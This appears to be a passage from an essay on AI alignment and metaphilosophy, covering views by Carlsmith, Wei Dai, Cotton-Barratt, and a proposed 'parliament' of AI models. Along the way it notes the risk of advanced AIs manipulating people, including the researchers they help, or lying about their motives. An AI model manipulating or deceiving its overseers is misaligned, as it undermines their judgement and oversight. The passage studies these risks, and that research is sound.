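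An AI needs the ability and the disposition to do this. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability by default, but thinks the disposition is harder to ensure.

Carlsmith thinks people don't have to answer the big philosophical questions now, or even know what procedure would answer them. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. Its concepts can even differ slightly from ours, since an AI with a somewhat inhuman idea of honesty might still be honest in all the cases that matter. He would therefore start by building AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to work out how to build AIs that people can trust with subtler decisions.

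The problem of manipulation doesn't fit this order of work. A very capable AI could predict how people will react to almost anything it says, so it would constantly have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. It often couldn't ask people, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or the wording of the question might determine the answer. The AIs helping people with the research could also manipulate them. Carlsmith acknowledges that this problem may be too urgent to postpone.

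Wei Dai doubted that Carlsmith's methods were enough. Many of them rely on humans to provide examples of good philosophy or judge the results, which is slow and expensive, and nobody has a trustworthy final check. AIs might become better than humans at most things while remaining bad at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way to avoid this, which is that the AIs might realise they were bad at philosophy and understand why this called for a pause. He thought they would probably lack this understanding too, but that this gap might be easier to fix.

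Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about AI strategy, distinguishes two levels of skill. *Weak philosophical competence* is roughly the ability to reason well about complex questions whose empirical answers nobody can test yet. *Strong philosophical competence* extends to questions that may have no empirical answer, such as those in metaethics. If weak competence were enough to prevent disasters, developers could leave strong competence for later.

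One reader objected that high-energy physics and the science of consciousness both seem to fit the definition of weak competence, yet an AI could be superhuman at both and still do something its owner would regard as terrible if she were better informed. Cotton-Barratt agreed that an AI trained in particular fields might lack the general skill. But if it did well in several such fields without training in any of them, he would expect it to have that skill. Developers could test for this by asking an AI questions that experiments have since settled, provided it hadn't seen the results.

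Dale and Saad propose a design that doesn't require developers to choose a moral theory or a metaethical view. It gives power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only if a majority or all of its members agree. In a toy version, three copies of GPT-4 each represent a different moral theory and a different view of what morality is. The developers invent evidence that humans' belief that early death is bad has nothing to do with any moral truth, then offer the parliament a slightly larger budget in exchange for killing someone. If a single member votes against the offer, the parliament does nothing.

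Suppose a parliament of three models acts only when all three agree, and each has a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument. If their errors are independent, all three will fall for it only 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model probably share blind spots. If 5% of bad arguments exploit a flaw that all three share, the parliament will accept about 5% of bad arguments. Requiring unanimity also blocks good decisions. If each member independently approves a good action 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, and ten members 35%.

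Dale and Saad acknowledge that this design is useful only where doing nothing is safe, so it wouldn't work for combat or driving on a motorway. A parliament also represents only the views its designers thought to include, so if nobody has considered the correct view, it will have no votes.

### Which arguments apply to which kind of separation

| Kind of separation | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
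|---|---|---|
| By definition | Motives differ from knowledge and skill | An AI needs some account of what wanting is |
| In research | The problems call for different techniques | Researchers may neglect the half they leave out |
| In time | People can finish the philosophy later, with help from obedient AIs | Competition or manipulation may cause permanent mistakes first |
| In the finished system | People can approve the important decisions | An AI with good motives can reason badly or change its goals |

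Armstrong claims that a powerful AI needs to know most of human values to avoid harmful side effects, and a well-meaning AI could make mistakes about bargains, threats and simulated minds. Both points concern the finished system, so they don't imply that the same researchers have to work on both motives and philosophy.

Someone has to work out which problems can be separated from the rest. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes private conversations in which four people explained why they weren't more concerned about metaphilosophy. One expects the first advanced AI to copy human minds onto computers and then defer to the copies on philosophical questions. Another believes that making AIs good at philosophy won't be very hard, and has an idea for doing it but is too busy to publish it. A third keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth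 considers it important and neglected, but is better suited to narrow alignment. These may all be sensible reasons for one person to work on something else, but if everyone has such a reason, nobody will do the work.

Christiano, Shah, Carlsmith and Wei Dai all accept that a well-meaning AI can make philosophical mistakes. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely such an AI is to make an irreversible mistake before people have learned to prevent it.

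### When everything counts as philosophy

Wei Dai suggests that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. If so, almost every new problem starts out as philosophy. Zhu's concept of metaphilosophical competence is broader still, because it includes rationality. An engineer who reasons badly may design a bridge that falls down, but that doesn't make bridge design a metaphilosophical problem. If "alignment requires metaphilosophical competence" means only that an AI shouldn't reason badly, the claim is true but not very informative.

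Zhu argued for grouping these skills together on the grounds that philosophy is a special case of science, in which the data are our intuitions about what a concept should mean and the hypotheses are definitions that try to fit them. The data are sparse and noisy, but he suspects that a sufficiently rational machine wouldn't find philosophy confusing. If he is right, "metaphilosophy-complete" means little more than "AI-complete", and developers will get philosophical skill along with general intelligence.

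A reader replied that good intuitions need a source, and that rationality isn't obviously one. The reader also thought that somebody could discover a method for philosophy without being able to use it efficiently, and that a machine could work out what rationality is without being motivated to act rationally. Anyone who claims that a problem "needs philosophy" should therefore specify whether it needs a method, a skill or a motive.

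To be useful, the label "metaphilosophy-complete" has to exclude several kinds of problem:

- *Problems whose solution doesn't depend on the philosophy.* Philosophers disagree about what numbers are, but a bridge needs the same amount of steel whoever is right.
- *Problems that need one philosophical answer.* A court might have to decide whether a computer copy of a dead woman's mind can inherit her house. It needs a view about personal identity, not a method for settling every philosophical question.
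- *Problems that people can eventually check.* An engineer who predicts whether a new alloy will crack within fifty years has to reason carefully without a test, but the alloy will either crack or not.
- *Problems for which any reasonable answer will do.* Carlsmith's example is whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

This leaves problems that nobody can solve without being able to answer philosophical questions in general, including ones the designers didn't foresee. One example is building an adviser that people could trust on any moral question. Anyone who calls another problem metaphilosophy-complete should be able to explain how people could use its solution to settle a philosophical question it wasn't designed for. Without that explanation, "philosophy-dependent" would be a more accurate label.
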